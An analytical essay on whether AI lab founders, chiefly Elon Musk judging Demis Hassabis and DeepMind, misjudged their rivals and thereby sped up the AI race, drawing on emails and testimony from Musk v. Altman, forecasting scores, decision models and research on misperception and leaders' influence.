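# How the founders of AI labs judged their rivals, and whether it sped up the AI race

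## The founders, the labs and the surviving records

Many founders of the leading AI companies have known one another for more than a decade. From 2014 on, several of them described a rival lab as dangerous because of the person who ran it. The best documented case is Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who feared what Demis Hassabis might do while running DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London. Musk later co-founded OpenAI, which he has called a counterweight to Google. He left it in 2018 and started a competitor in 2023. His lawsuit against OpenAI has since made public a good deal of the founders' private correspondence.

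The labs all aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The founders thought that control of AGI could give one person or company enormous power, so they cared a lot about who ran the other labs. Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster, or to take less care, because others might get there first. A race can therefore speed up because labs reach a given capability sooner or because they release it after less testing.

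### People and dates

Hassabis, a chess prodigy who later earned a doctorate in neuroscience, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Musk was an early investor. Google, then run by its co-founder Larry Page, bought the company in 2014.

OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015. Besides Musk, its founders included Sam Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and later OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, an engineer who became its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist. Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk's who has children with him, acted as his liaison to OpenAI and later sat on its board. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and an early donor to OpenAI, also sat on the board.

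OpenAI's timeline, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), covers what happened next. In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they negotiated over a for-profit company. The talks failed over who would control it. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money. Microsoft invested that year.

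Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Musk started xAI in 2023.

OpenAI posted its timeline during the lawsuit, as an argument against Musk. The dates are reliable because the two sides agreed on the outline of the company's history before trial, but the wording around them is advocacy. For example, OpenAI wrote in one heading that Musk demanded "majority equity, absolute control".

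### The question in four claims

Did personal hostility between founders make the race faster than it would otherwise have been? A "yes" depends on four claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. The founders judged rivals as persons. They explained what a lab might do by the character of the individual in charge.
2. The judgement was wrong, or the person who held it had closed it to evidence.
3. The judgement changed what the founders did: whom they funded, hired, left or refused to work with.
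4. What they did sped up the race, beyond what money, computing power, talent and technical opportunity would have produced whoever ran the labs.

The four claims are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent. The claims also need different evidence. A private email can come close to settling whether Musk saw DeepMind as an extension of Hassabis. To judge whether he was wrong, we have to compare his view with what Hassabis was doing and intended to do. To judge whether the race sped up, we have to estimate what would have happened if the founders had seen their rivals differently, and private emails can't settle that.

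The founders may also have been right about a rival and still have sped up the race. The cause would then be an accurate perception of danger, and the remedy, if there is one, would be quite different.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit, and filed a new one in federal court in August. By the time of the trial, he was accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, for diverting an organisation he had funded for the public good to other ends, and of unjustly enriching themselves. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he wanted Altman removed from OpenAI's board and damages paid to its charitable arm. Altman and OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. They said Musk knew this, and sued because he could not have sole control and wanted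 to help xAI.

The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. The jurors applied a three-year time limit and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduced part of the verdict form, where the jurors had answered only questions about timing. Musk said he would appeal, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted him calling Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge". According to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, his lawyers were preparing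 the appeal eight days after the verdict, and a second phase on antitrust claims was still possible.

No court has decided whose account of OpenAI's founding is true. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported a week before the verdict that Gonzalez Rogers had told the courtroom the trial came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors reached their verdict without having to decide that. At most, their finding implies that Musk had reason to sue earlier than he did. It doesn't prove that Musk invented his fears or that OpenAI's founders dealt honestly with him, because the jurors never considered either question.

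### What each kind of record is worth

The best evidence of what a founder thought at the time is what he wrote then. In 2016 Musk did not know how events would turn out, and he was probably not writing with a trial in mind. But most of these documents were written to someone the writer wanted something from. Altman's first emails about an AI lab went to a man whose money and public backing he hoped to get. When Musk warned OpenAI's leaders about DeepMind in February 2016, he also asked them to give the company "a high sense of urgency". He may well have believed every word, but because he was trying to motivate the staff, his warning is a poor measure of how likely he thought the danger was. Brockman's private journal is better in this respect, because he had no one else to persuade.

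Some of the emails are also hearsay. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* describes one in which Zilis summarised a conversation with Altman, including what he had told her about the feelings of the board member Holden Karnofsky. One of the most quoted statements of Musk's fear of Hassabis is also second-hand. It comes from an email in which Brockman and Sutskever told Musk what he was worried about. Second-hand statements need corroboration, and Musk's own emails from the year before support this one.

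Sworn testimony is the next best evidence, though clearly weaker. Witnesses can be prosecuted for lying, and the other side's lawyers can confront them with their old emails. But the witnesses in Oakland had a lot at stake and were describing events that were in some cases a decade or more old. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. On his first day on the stand, Musk traced OpenAI's origins to an insult from Page, who he said had once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). The quarrel may have happened much as he described it, but published accounts disagree on whether it took place in 2013 or 2015. It may also have been only one of several reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015, even if Musk remembered it in 2026 as the main one. Altman's testimony calls for the same caution. He said the founders had not wanted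 AGI "under the control of any one person", which is a plausible account of their views in 2015 but also suited his defence against Musk, who had asked for control.

Founders' recollections can be wrong even about simpler matters than their motives. Musk tweeted in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, but AP puts the figure at $38 million.

Interviews in books carry even less weight, because nobody is under oath and the subject can choose what to tell, but they can be the only source available. Mallaby (2026) talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine*. He also drew on people with reasons to contradict Hassabis, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from Hassabis. According to the publisher, Hassabis lambasts the leaders of Silicon Valley in these conversations. His remarks are good evidence of what he was willing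 to tell a biographer in the 2020s, when his lab was competing with OpenAI for customers, but weaker evidence of what he thought of Musk or Altman in 2016.

Anonymous sources in the press carry the least weight, because readers cannot tell whether they witnessed the events they describe or whom they might want to hurt. Their accounts are more credible when several people with different interests agree, or when the reporter has seen documents. Without such support, they are only a reason to investigate further.

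### How the lawsuit shaped the record

This ranking favours the emails, and mostly lawyers decided which emails the public would see. In a civil case, each side can demand documents relevant to the legal claims, and a judge can order people to hand them over. MLex (2025) reported that a judge ordered Sutskever to produce a memo about Brockman that OpenAI's board had reviewed before it fired Altman in November 2023. Some of this material then enters the court file and becomes public. Heath (2026) had read thousands of pages of it by January 2026 for *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

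The trial narrowed the selection of records. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) limited the parties to exhibits from lists they had submitted, and gave Musk and the OpenAI defendants 24 hours each to present their cases, including opening and closing arguments. It also required lawyers to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m., which helps historians, but the parties were to negotiate over keeping Microsoft's proprietary documents sealed.

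Everyone who chose the documents was trying to win a case about a charity and its money, so documents on company structure, donations and control had an obvious use. Evidence of whether Hassabis was trustworthy had very little, and Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer that the risk of AI destroying humanity was outside the scope of the trial. The public record therefore contains a lot about who wanted to run OpenAI but little about whether the founders were right about DeepMind.

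Quotations can also leave out part of a sentence. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting during a 2017 call that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed the notes of that call, where the sentence continues "and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The omitted words refer to kinds of for-profit company and change the meaning considerably.

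OpenAI also left text out. The filing had quoted several lines from Brockman's journal for November 2017, and OpenAI responded by posting longer passages. One of them breaks off with a bracketed ellipsis directly after Brockman's prediction that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him". The omitted text may be trivial. The longer text also includes a line missing from the filing's excerpt, "the true answer is that we want him out". That line is among the more believable parts of the post because it reflects badly on OpenAI.

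The 2024 timeline is also redacted, with black bars over names, addresses and whole passages, and no reason given. Two of those passages are in the February 2016 email in which Musk estimated the odds of DeepMind's success. The second is at the very end of the email, so his closing remarks are missing.

The lack of internal correspondence from DeepMind and Anthropic leaves a larger gap than the redactions do. Google and Anthropic were not parties to the case, and far less of the two labs' correspondence is public. Hassabis's messages tend to be public only if he sent them to the other camp, as with a January 2016 email to Musk that OpenAI's lawyers used as an exhibit. Otherwise, DeepMind appears in the emails as its rivals described it. When OpenAI was hiring its first researchers, Altman wrote that he had "just got word" of massive counteroffers from DeepMind "to try to kill it". The offers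 may have been real, but the motive is an interpretation by Altman or whoever told him about them. DeepMind's managers may have thought they were simply keeping good people.

The unevenness of the surviving records matters most for the second of the four claims, that the founders misjudged their rivals. Musk's opinion of Hassabis survives in his own words, while the letters that might show what Hassabis intended are mostly unavailable. The unevenness also makes Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever look more suspicious than other founders, perhaps unfairly, because their private messages are public. Hassabis, Page and Amodei may have written equally harsh things in private.

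## What it means to misjudge a rival

Threat perception is a judgement that someone else is both able and willing to do serious harm, so it combines an estimate of capability with an estimate of intention. Musk made both estimates in an email to Brockman in February 2016. On capability, he wrote that the people at DeepMind were "obviously making major progress". On intention, he wrote that if they won, it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". He could have been right about one and wrong about the other. Capability is much easier to check afterwards than intention, because labs publish papers, hire people and release products.

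A misperception can be a judgement that is wrong in fact, or one that was unreasonable given the evidence available at the time. A judgement often has one of these faults without the other. A forecaster who gives rain a 10 percent chance may have weighed the evidence well even if it rains, while someone who picks the winner of a horse race from a dream is right only by luck.

In *Psychology and Security*, the political scientist Robert Jervis describes a case of this kind from the Cold War. The Nixon administration agreed to ban effective missile defences while leaving both sides free to build weapons that could destroy the other's missiles. If the Soviet Union had been as strong and hostile as the administration believed, the agreement would have left the United States open to a first strike. The agreement did little damage because the administration was wrong about the Soviet Union, so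 the administration deserves no credit for the good result.

Both standards matter for the founders. What happened to the race depended on the facts, but the founders had to act before they knew them, so it is fair to blame them only for judgements that were unreasonable at the time. Better reasoning can correct an unreasonable belief, but a founder who reasoned well from poor evidence needed better evidence, which was often inside the rival lab.

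### Jervis on why people misread each other

Jervis set out his theory in a 1968 article, "Hypotheses on Misperception", and a 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He was writing about governments, but most of his claims are about how people in general handle evidence about an opponent.

Jervis's central claim is that people tend to see what they expect to see. Their expectations affect what they notice, and they fit ambiguous evidence to the beliefs they hold. He did not think this was always irrational, because a scientist who abandoned a well-supported theory at the first odd measurement would make no progress. This tendency becomes a problem when someone holds a belief so firmly that no result could count against it, or treats an event that fits several explanations as proof of their own.

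Jervis also argued that people see a rival as more centrally directed than it is, and that they overrate how far others' actions are aimed at them. When a rival does something that hurts us, we tend to assume the harm was intended and overlook the rival's other reasons. Altman seems to have done this in December 2015, when he wrote in an email that DeepMind was making counteroffers to kill OpenAI and seemed to be "planning to go to war over this".

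But sometimes founders are right that a rival is paying attention to them. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an email from May 2016, when OpenAI was five months old, in which Brockman told Musk that Google's policy staff wanted to speak with him. They apparently feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that closed-source AI was wrong. OpenAI's founders may still have exaggerated Google's hostility.

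Anybody might make the errors described so far, whatever they wanted to be true. A motivated bias is an error that serves something a person wants to believe or do. In 1976 Jervis explained misperception almost entirely by the limits of human reasoning, and he later called that "a blinkered view of life". He came to think that people often distort their estimates to avoid a painful choice. His example is the Bush administration before the Iraq war. He believes its members sincerely felt a high sense of threat, and so could not bring themselves to see that an occupation would probably be long and costly. The bias affected estimates that would have made it harder to act on their fear.

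It is hard to tell from outside whether a founder misjudged a rival because of the evidence or because of a motive. If the belief came from the evidence, people with other interests who saw the same evidence should tend to share it. A belief that came from a motive should change when the motive does, or appear only where it is useful to the founder.

### What Musk predicted and what happened

Musk first put a number on DeepMind's chances on 19 February 2016. He wrote that its chance of "creating a deep mind", by which he presumably meant something like AGI, was rising every year. In two to three years it might not be past 50 percent, he wrote, "but it likely moves past 10%". Three weeks earlier, DeepMind had announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player, which many researchers had expected to take another decade.

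DeepMind had not built AGI by early 2019, or by any later date that would support a stronger version of the forecast. But someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 10 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, which is very good.

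It is harder to say whether 10 percent was reasonable. Sutskever replied the same morning, in an email that OpenAI later published, that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He said nobody had worked out how to make machines learn well without labelled examples, apply what they learned in one task to another, or keep learning over a lifetime, and the field was "doing pretty badly with language". DeepMind faced the same problems, so this was a good argument for a lower number, though Sutskever didn't suggest one. He was also one of the best-informed people Musk could have asked.

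By July 2017, however, Sutskever was more optimistic than Musk had been. He told Musk in an email that within four years a lab might run experiments so large that there was "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm, which he expected to take another two to four years. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that OpenAI would solve the problem of adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August. Neither prediction came true. Sutskever was asking for money to buy computers, so his optimism may deserve less weight. Even so, Musk's 10 percent was well within the range of what serious researchers around him believed.

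Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes a 2016 email to Sutskever in which Musk felt that DeepMind was "playing the Super Bowl" while OpenAI was "playing the Puppy Bowl". The Super Bowl is the final of the American football season, and the Puppy Bowl is a television programme in which puppies chase toys in a model stadium. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head* names Brockman as a second recipient, and reports that Musk called a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding "extremely alarming".

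This was a fair description of the two labs' resources. The Verge found that OpenAI's 2016 tax return listed 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600. He estimated that DeepMind had 50 per researcher, plus 5,000 rented from Brain for AlphaGo, and he had heard that DeepMind's researchers ran short whenever Brain was busy. Hassabis therefore could not use Google's computers freely, although Musk often wrote "DeepMind/Google" as if he could.

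In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla the year before, sent him a count of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had 83, and the top universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk wrote to OpenAI's leaders the same afternoon that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and needed "immediate and dramatic action".

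The count was decent evidence that Google was the largest research organisation in the field, but poor evidence that everyone else would fail. Karpathy had warned that it was an imperfect measure because some companies care less about publishing. Musk had also seen evidence that OpenAI could succeed. In August 2017 its program had beaten the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and he had called that "the triggering event" for the company's next step. OpenAI's success made him more ambitious for it, but doesn't seem to have made him any less worried about Google. Jervis would expect roughly this reaction from someone with a settled belief, but we would also expect it from someone who correctly noticed that DeepMind was improving just as fast.

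Musk's last forecast in the series, from 26 December 2018, was the most extreme. He wrote that the chance of OpenAI mattering next to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%" unless there was "a dramatic change in execution and resources". He added that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He also wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out when it posted the email. The Tech Emails Files, a searchable archive of such documents, gives the name as Demis.

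Musk predicted that OpenAI would fail unless it changed dramatically, but people who quote this forecast often leave out the condition. The archive's headline for the email is "The probability of OpenAI being relevant is 0%". In their reply to Musk's first lawsuit, Brockman, Sutskever and colleagues (2024) wrote that he "told us we would fail". OpenAI did change in 2019, when it set up a capped-profit company and took investment from Microsoft, so it would be unfair to judge Musk's forecast as if he had ruled out success altogether.

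Musk was still wrong, though by less than his critics suggest. Seven weeks after his email, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, before it had set up the new company or received Microsoft's money. GPT-3 followed in 2020. By then OpenAI had raised far less than "billions per year", and it was ahead of DeepMind in what turned out to be the most important line of research. Musk had also put the probability at 0 percent ("Not 1%"), and when an event given that probability happens, the forecast gets a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

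### Why the forecasts failed

DeepMind came late to large language models. According to Mallaby's history, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence", and around 2019 they underestimated how much making a model bigger would improve it. DeepMind published its first very large language model, Gopher, in December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3. The lab had the money and the talent, and Google's own researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind the GPT models, in 2017. Musk had judged DeepMind by its resources and hadn't allowed for the possibility that it would use them on the wrong thing.

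This would have been hard to foresee in 2018, but Musk did have a clue. On 17 December, nine days before Musk's 0 percent email, Altman sent him a progress report. Altman began with Dota and robot hands, then wrote that OpenAI was "making fast progress on language". He hoped to have short stories and "a good dialogue bot" within a year. In hindsight this was the most important part of the email, but Altman had listed it third, and at the time it probably read like one more hopeful item.

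Altman didn't draw the conclusion either. In October 2020, after GPT-3, he texted Musk that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". He was defending his deal with Microsoft, so he had a reason to stress how much money OpenAI needed. But OpenAI was ahead in language models, and he still described DeepMind as the lab to catch.

Google eventually recovered. It merged DeepMind with Google Brain under Hassabis in 2023, and Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credits him with making OpenAI declare a "code red". Musk's forecasts therefore look worst when compared with the world of late 2022, and rather better a few years later. He was right that Google would remain a formidable competitor for a long time, but wrong that nobody outside Google and Tesla could keep up.

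The exception for Tesla is the best evidence of a motivated bias. In February 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that only Tesla, his own company, could "even hope to hold a candle to Google". The same month he told Zilis that there was "little chance of OpenAI being a serious force if I focus on Tesla AI", and that he planned to recruit three or four of its people. The belief that OpenAI was doomed on its own made folding it into Tesla look like a rescue and, after he left, made his decision to leave look right.

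Musk's high opinion of DeepMind is harder to explain this way. In December 2016, well before the fight over control of OpenAI, he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that "Deepmind is moving very fast" and that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up. Sutskever's chip estimates and Altman's text four years later supported the same view. So Musk's fear of DeepMind was probably sincere and mostly based on evidence, while his belief that only Tesla could counter it was suspiciously convenient. This combination resembles Jervis's account of the Bush administration. But Jervis warns that it is "too easy" and condescending to claim, with hindsight, to see through other people's stated beliefs, and Musk did have an argument for Tesla, which had far more cash than OpenAI.

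### "Always overestimate competitors"

Musk might have agreed that his estimates were too high and still defended them. In the February 2016 email he wrote that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". In December 2018, when Altman answered that OpenAI had a good plan, Musk repeated the rule: "always overestimate competitors. You are doing the opposite."

There is something to this. Suppose a founder thinks that a rival will do serious harm with probability *p*, and that he can prevent it by acting now. If he acts and the threat was not real, he has wasted *C*, the cost of a false alarm. If he does nothing and the threat was real, he loses *L*. The other two outcomes cost him nothing. His expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C* if he acts and *p* × *L* if he doesn't, so he should act when

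*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a missed threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm (*C* = 1, *L* = 9), the threshold is 1/10. A founder should then act on any threat with more than a 10 percent chance of being real, even though nearly nine out of ten of his alarms just above the threshold will be false and he will look paranoid.

Musk's 10 percent for DeepMind is exactly at this threshold, but it covers only capability. Because *p* is the chance of harm, he also had to multiply by the chance that Hassabis would misuse AGI if he had it. If that chance is 50 percent, *p* falls to 5 percent, and acting makes sense only if *L* is more than 19 times *C*. Musk would no doubt have said that it was, since he thought the fate of humanity was at stake. But if *L* is 999 times *C*, the threshold is one in a thousand. Every serious AI lab exceeds that, including the one the founder is about to start,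 so the formula no longer helps him decide whom to fear.

The argument supports acting on a small probability, not overestimating a rival. The formula already accounts for a missed threat being worse than a false alarm, so a founder who also inflates the probability counts that difference twice. Suppose the true probability is 4 percent and he triples it to be safe. Believing it is 12 percent, he acts, at an expected cost of 0.96, when the expected cost of doing nothing was 0.36.

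Overestimating a rival can also lead a founder either to speed up or to give up. Musk's high opinion of DeepMind was a reason to hire faster in 2016 and a reason to give up on OpenAI in 2018, though OpenAI went on to overtake DeepMind. The rule seems cautious only if we assume that founders who fear a rival will always try harder.

The formula also assumes that acting removes the threat, but starting a second lab doesn't stop the first one. If the second lab prevents only a third of the expected harm, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *L*/3), which is 25 percent with the same numbers. At least by 2018, Musk did not expect a much larger effect. He thought that even with Tesla's money, the probability of being a counterweight to Google was "small".

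So far the founder has considered only what he himself could lose. But when one lab speeds up, the others have to pay more for researchers and have less time for testing. When Altman heard about DeepMind's counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk told Brockman to raise pay further, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Any lab that wanted the same people then had to match those offers.

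Suppose that two labs each see a 20 percent chance of serious harm from the other, that both estimates are correct, and that acting against a rival inflicts a loss of 2 on it. *C* and *L* are 1 and 9 as before, and acting again removes the threat. If neither lab acts, each has an expected loss of 1.8. If only one acts, its expected loss falls to 0.8 and the other's rises to 3.8. If both act, each has an expected loss of 2.8. Acting therefore lowers a lab's expected loss by 1 whatever the other does, but both labs are worse off if both act than if neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and founders can end up in it without being foolish, malicious or even mistaken.

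With these numbers, the two labs are better off acting only if the chance of harm is above 30 percent. Between 10 and 30 percent, each founder has good reason to act, even though both end up worse off when they do. Founders who overestimate the chance may act even when it is below 10 percent. If the true chance is 6 percent and both founders put it at 12 percent, both act, and each loses 2.94 on average instead of 0.54. Each founder then sees the other speeding up, which is a good reason to raise his estimate again, so their suspicion can keep growing.

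The numbers are invented, and with a large enough *L* the founders would be right to act. But the harm to everyone else is real, and Musk has come close to admitting it. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that he told the editor of *The Economist* that his attempt to counter Google's dominance of AI had unintentionally sped up the race he hoped to slow. He had considered the possibility early on. In April 2016, when he asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to sell OpenAI one of its first new supercomputers, he described the lab's goal as developing safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

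## Treating a company as one person

Musk judged DeepMind's chances mainly by its money, chips and researchers, but he usually pointed to Hassabis when explaining why its success would be a disaster. This is personalization, which means explaining what a rival organisation does, or may do, by the character of one person in it. The founders did this, but less often than one might guess from how often they wrote "Demis".

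### What it can be confused with

Someone can fear a company's resources without caring who runs it. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* describes pretrial testimony in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Microsoft had tracked DeepMind in the mid-2010s because deep neural networks were producing breakthroughs. He had known Hassabis only "a little". Microsoft would presumably have watched any lab with the same results.

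Founders can also object to what a leader says. Digitpatrox reports that in January 2016 Hassabis told Musk that open-sourcing AI, which OpenAI's founders were then promoting, was "actually very dangerous". Musk could have had that argument with anyone who held the same view, and it would have ended if Hassabis had changed his mind. A judgement of character goes further, because it is also a prediction about questions the person has never discussed.

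A rival can also be right that a leader matters. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and set its direction, so a rival could reasonably expect the lab to be weaker without him and still think him a decent man. But calling the lab dangerous because of his character is a mistake unless the rival has evidence both of what his character is and that he would have the power to act on it.

People sometimes use a founder's name as shorthand for his company. In 2023 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella that it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon". PC Gamer lists this as one sign of how much Hassabis preoccupied his rivals. But Murati probably just meant Google DeepMind and xAI, and she would have worried about any company hiring her staff.

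### Why a rival looks more unified than it is

Jervis argued that people think a rival is more centrally directed than it is because they see only its finished policy. They miss the bargaining, misunderstandings and ignored instructions behind it, so they look for a plan that would explain everything, even though they know no such plan would explain what their own side does.

For example, on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile battery shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. Soviet generals in Cuba had given the order without the approval of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, but President Kennedy and his advisers took the attack as a deliberate escalation by Moscow.

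When Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" in 2016, Google had two AI labs on different continents that shared a supply of chips. Google didn't merge the labs until 2023. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an interview replayed in The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?* that combining them was "harder than it sounds" and compared it to merging Stanford and MIT.

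Even DeepMind may have been less united than its rivals thought. In 2018 Zilis passed on a rumour to Musk that some of Hassabis's inner group were meeting in a London coffee shop, without their phones, to talk away from him. She presented it as a reason to worry about Hassabis. This is hearsay, but if it was true, some of DeepMind's most senior people were already acting independently of him, which is a reason to put less weight on any one man's plans.

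People can see a rival company as a single disciplined unit without blaming its leader. But once they believe the company is following one plan, they naturally ask whose plan it is, and the leader is often the only person there they know.

Psychologists have studied the next step, which is inferring what someone is like from what he does. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read a short essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable). Students who believed the writer had chosen the side put the pro-Castro writer at about 60 and the anti-Castro writer at about 17. Other students were told that an instructor had assigned the side, which made the essay almost worthless as evidence of the writer's opinion, but they still put the two writers at about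 44 and 23. The gap had fallen by half, so the students had allowed for the circumstances, but not enough. Lee Ross later named this tendency the fundamental attribution error.

A founder can easily make the same mistake about a competitor, as Altman may have done when he heard about DeepMind's counteroffers.

In *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies and found almost no general tendency for people to explain other people's behaviour by character more than they do their own. The tendency did appear when the behaviour had bad results, and most of what a successful rival does is bad for its competitors.

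Jones and Harris's students also knew the writers only from one essay, whereas Musk had known Hassabis for years and had invested in his company. The experiment is a reason to check Musk's judgement, but it cannot show that he was wrong.

### When leaders change what happens

Some organisations behave differently under different leaders. Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack argued in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (2001) that scholars of international relations had neglected the influence of individual leaders. One of their cases is Germany before the First World War. Otto von Bismarck, its chancellor until 1890, used alliances to keep France isolated and avoided alarming Germany's other neighbours. Kaiser Wilhelm II then took control of foreign policy, let a treaty with Russia lapse and built a navy that alarmed Britain. Germany's location had not changed, and its growing strength doesn't explain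 why he used that strength so clumsily.

Byman and Pollack chose cases with unusually forceful leaders, so their cases can't show how much a typical leader matters. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken came closer to an answer in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). A leader's effect on the economy is normally hard to separate from the economy's effect on the leader, because voters and plotters remove leaders when things go badly. Jones and Olken studied 57 national leaders who had died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such a death has little to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

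Jones and Olken tested whether growth shifted by more than usual in either direction after a leader died. They didn't use the average change because some successors are better than the leader who died and others are worse, so the effects could cancel out. They found larger shifts than usual, and estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, enough to make an economy about 16 percent larger after ten years. The effect came from autocracies. They detected none in democracies, where other institutions limit what a leader can do.

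*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, studied companies rather than countries in a similar way, using Danish chief executives' stays in hospital. Firms became less profitable while their chief executive was in hospital, but not when other senior managers were. The effect was larger in growing firms and in industries that depend on highly skilled staff. DeepMind was growing, and its main shortages were skilled staff and chips.

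This research makes it reasonable to care who runs a rival lab. Byman and Pollack expected leaders to matter most when power is concentrated, when institutions conflict and when circumstances are changing fast. Musk feared such a moment, in which one person controls AGI and nobody can overrule him. But Hassabis was far from that position in 2016, because Google owned DeepMind and he depended on it for computers. To fear Hassabis more than Google, Musk needed a reason to think Hassabis would escape the company's control before or soon after he built AGI.

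The studies also measure whether leaders matter, not whether competitors can tell in advance which leaders will be dangerous. Jones and Olken could observe economic growth after a leader died, but a founder has to guess what a rival would do with a technology that nobody has built.

### A substitution test

One way to tell whether a founder fears the leader of a rival lab is to imagine someone equally able running that lab, with the same owner, staff and computers. If the founder would be just as alarmed, the actual leader is not the reason.

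Most cases will fall somewhere in between, so it helps to put numbers on them. Let *c* be the chance that the lab builds AGI first, and *m* the chance that its current head would then misuse it. The chance of harm is *c* × *m*. If an ordinary head would misuse AGI with probability *m*₀, the share of the alarm that is due to the current head is

(*c* × *m* − *c* × *m*₀) / (*c* × *m*) = 1 − *m*₀ / *m*.

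Suppose a founder thinks a rival company has a 10 percent chance (*c*) of building AGI and its head has a 50 percent chance (*m*) of misusing it, which makes the chance of harm 5 percent. If the founder thinks an ordinary head would misuse AGI 40 percent of the time (*m*₀), replacing the rival's head with an ordinary one would still leave a 4 percent chance of harm, so only a fifth of the alarm is about the person. If *m*₀ is 5 percent, nine-tenths of it is. This share doesn't depend on *c*, so a breakthrough at DeepMind should make a rival more afraid without increasing the share of the fear that is about DeepMind's head.

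The replacement has to be equally able because a weaker leader would also lower *c*. Musk might have worried less about DeepMind if a mediocre scientist had run it, whatever he thought of Hassabis's character.

Founders seldom wrote down what they would have thought of a rival company if somebody else had run it, so we have to infer it. What they proposed to do is often a better guide than whom they named. A founder who fears a company's computers will want to buy more computers, while one who fears its head will want to restrain or replace him. This test can identify only what the fear was about, and a fear that is mostly about one person may still be correct.

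### What the founders' messages show

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He did not mention Hassabis, and his argument would be the same whoever ran DeepMind. Nothing in the message suggests that "Google" was a tactful way to refer to Page, whom Musk knew well, though it might have been.

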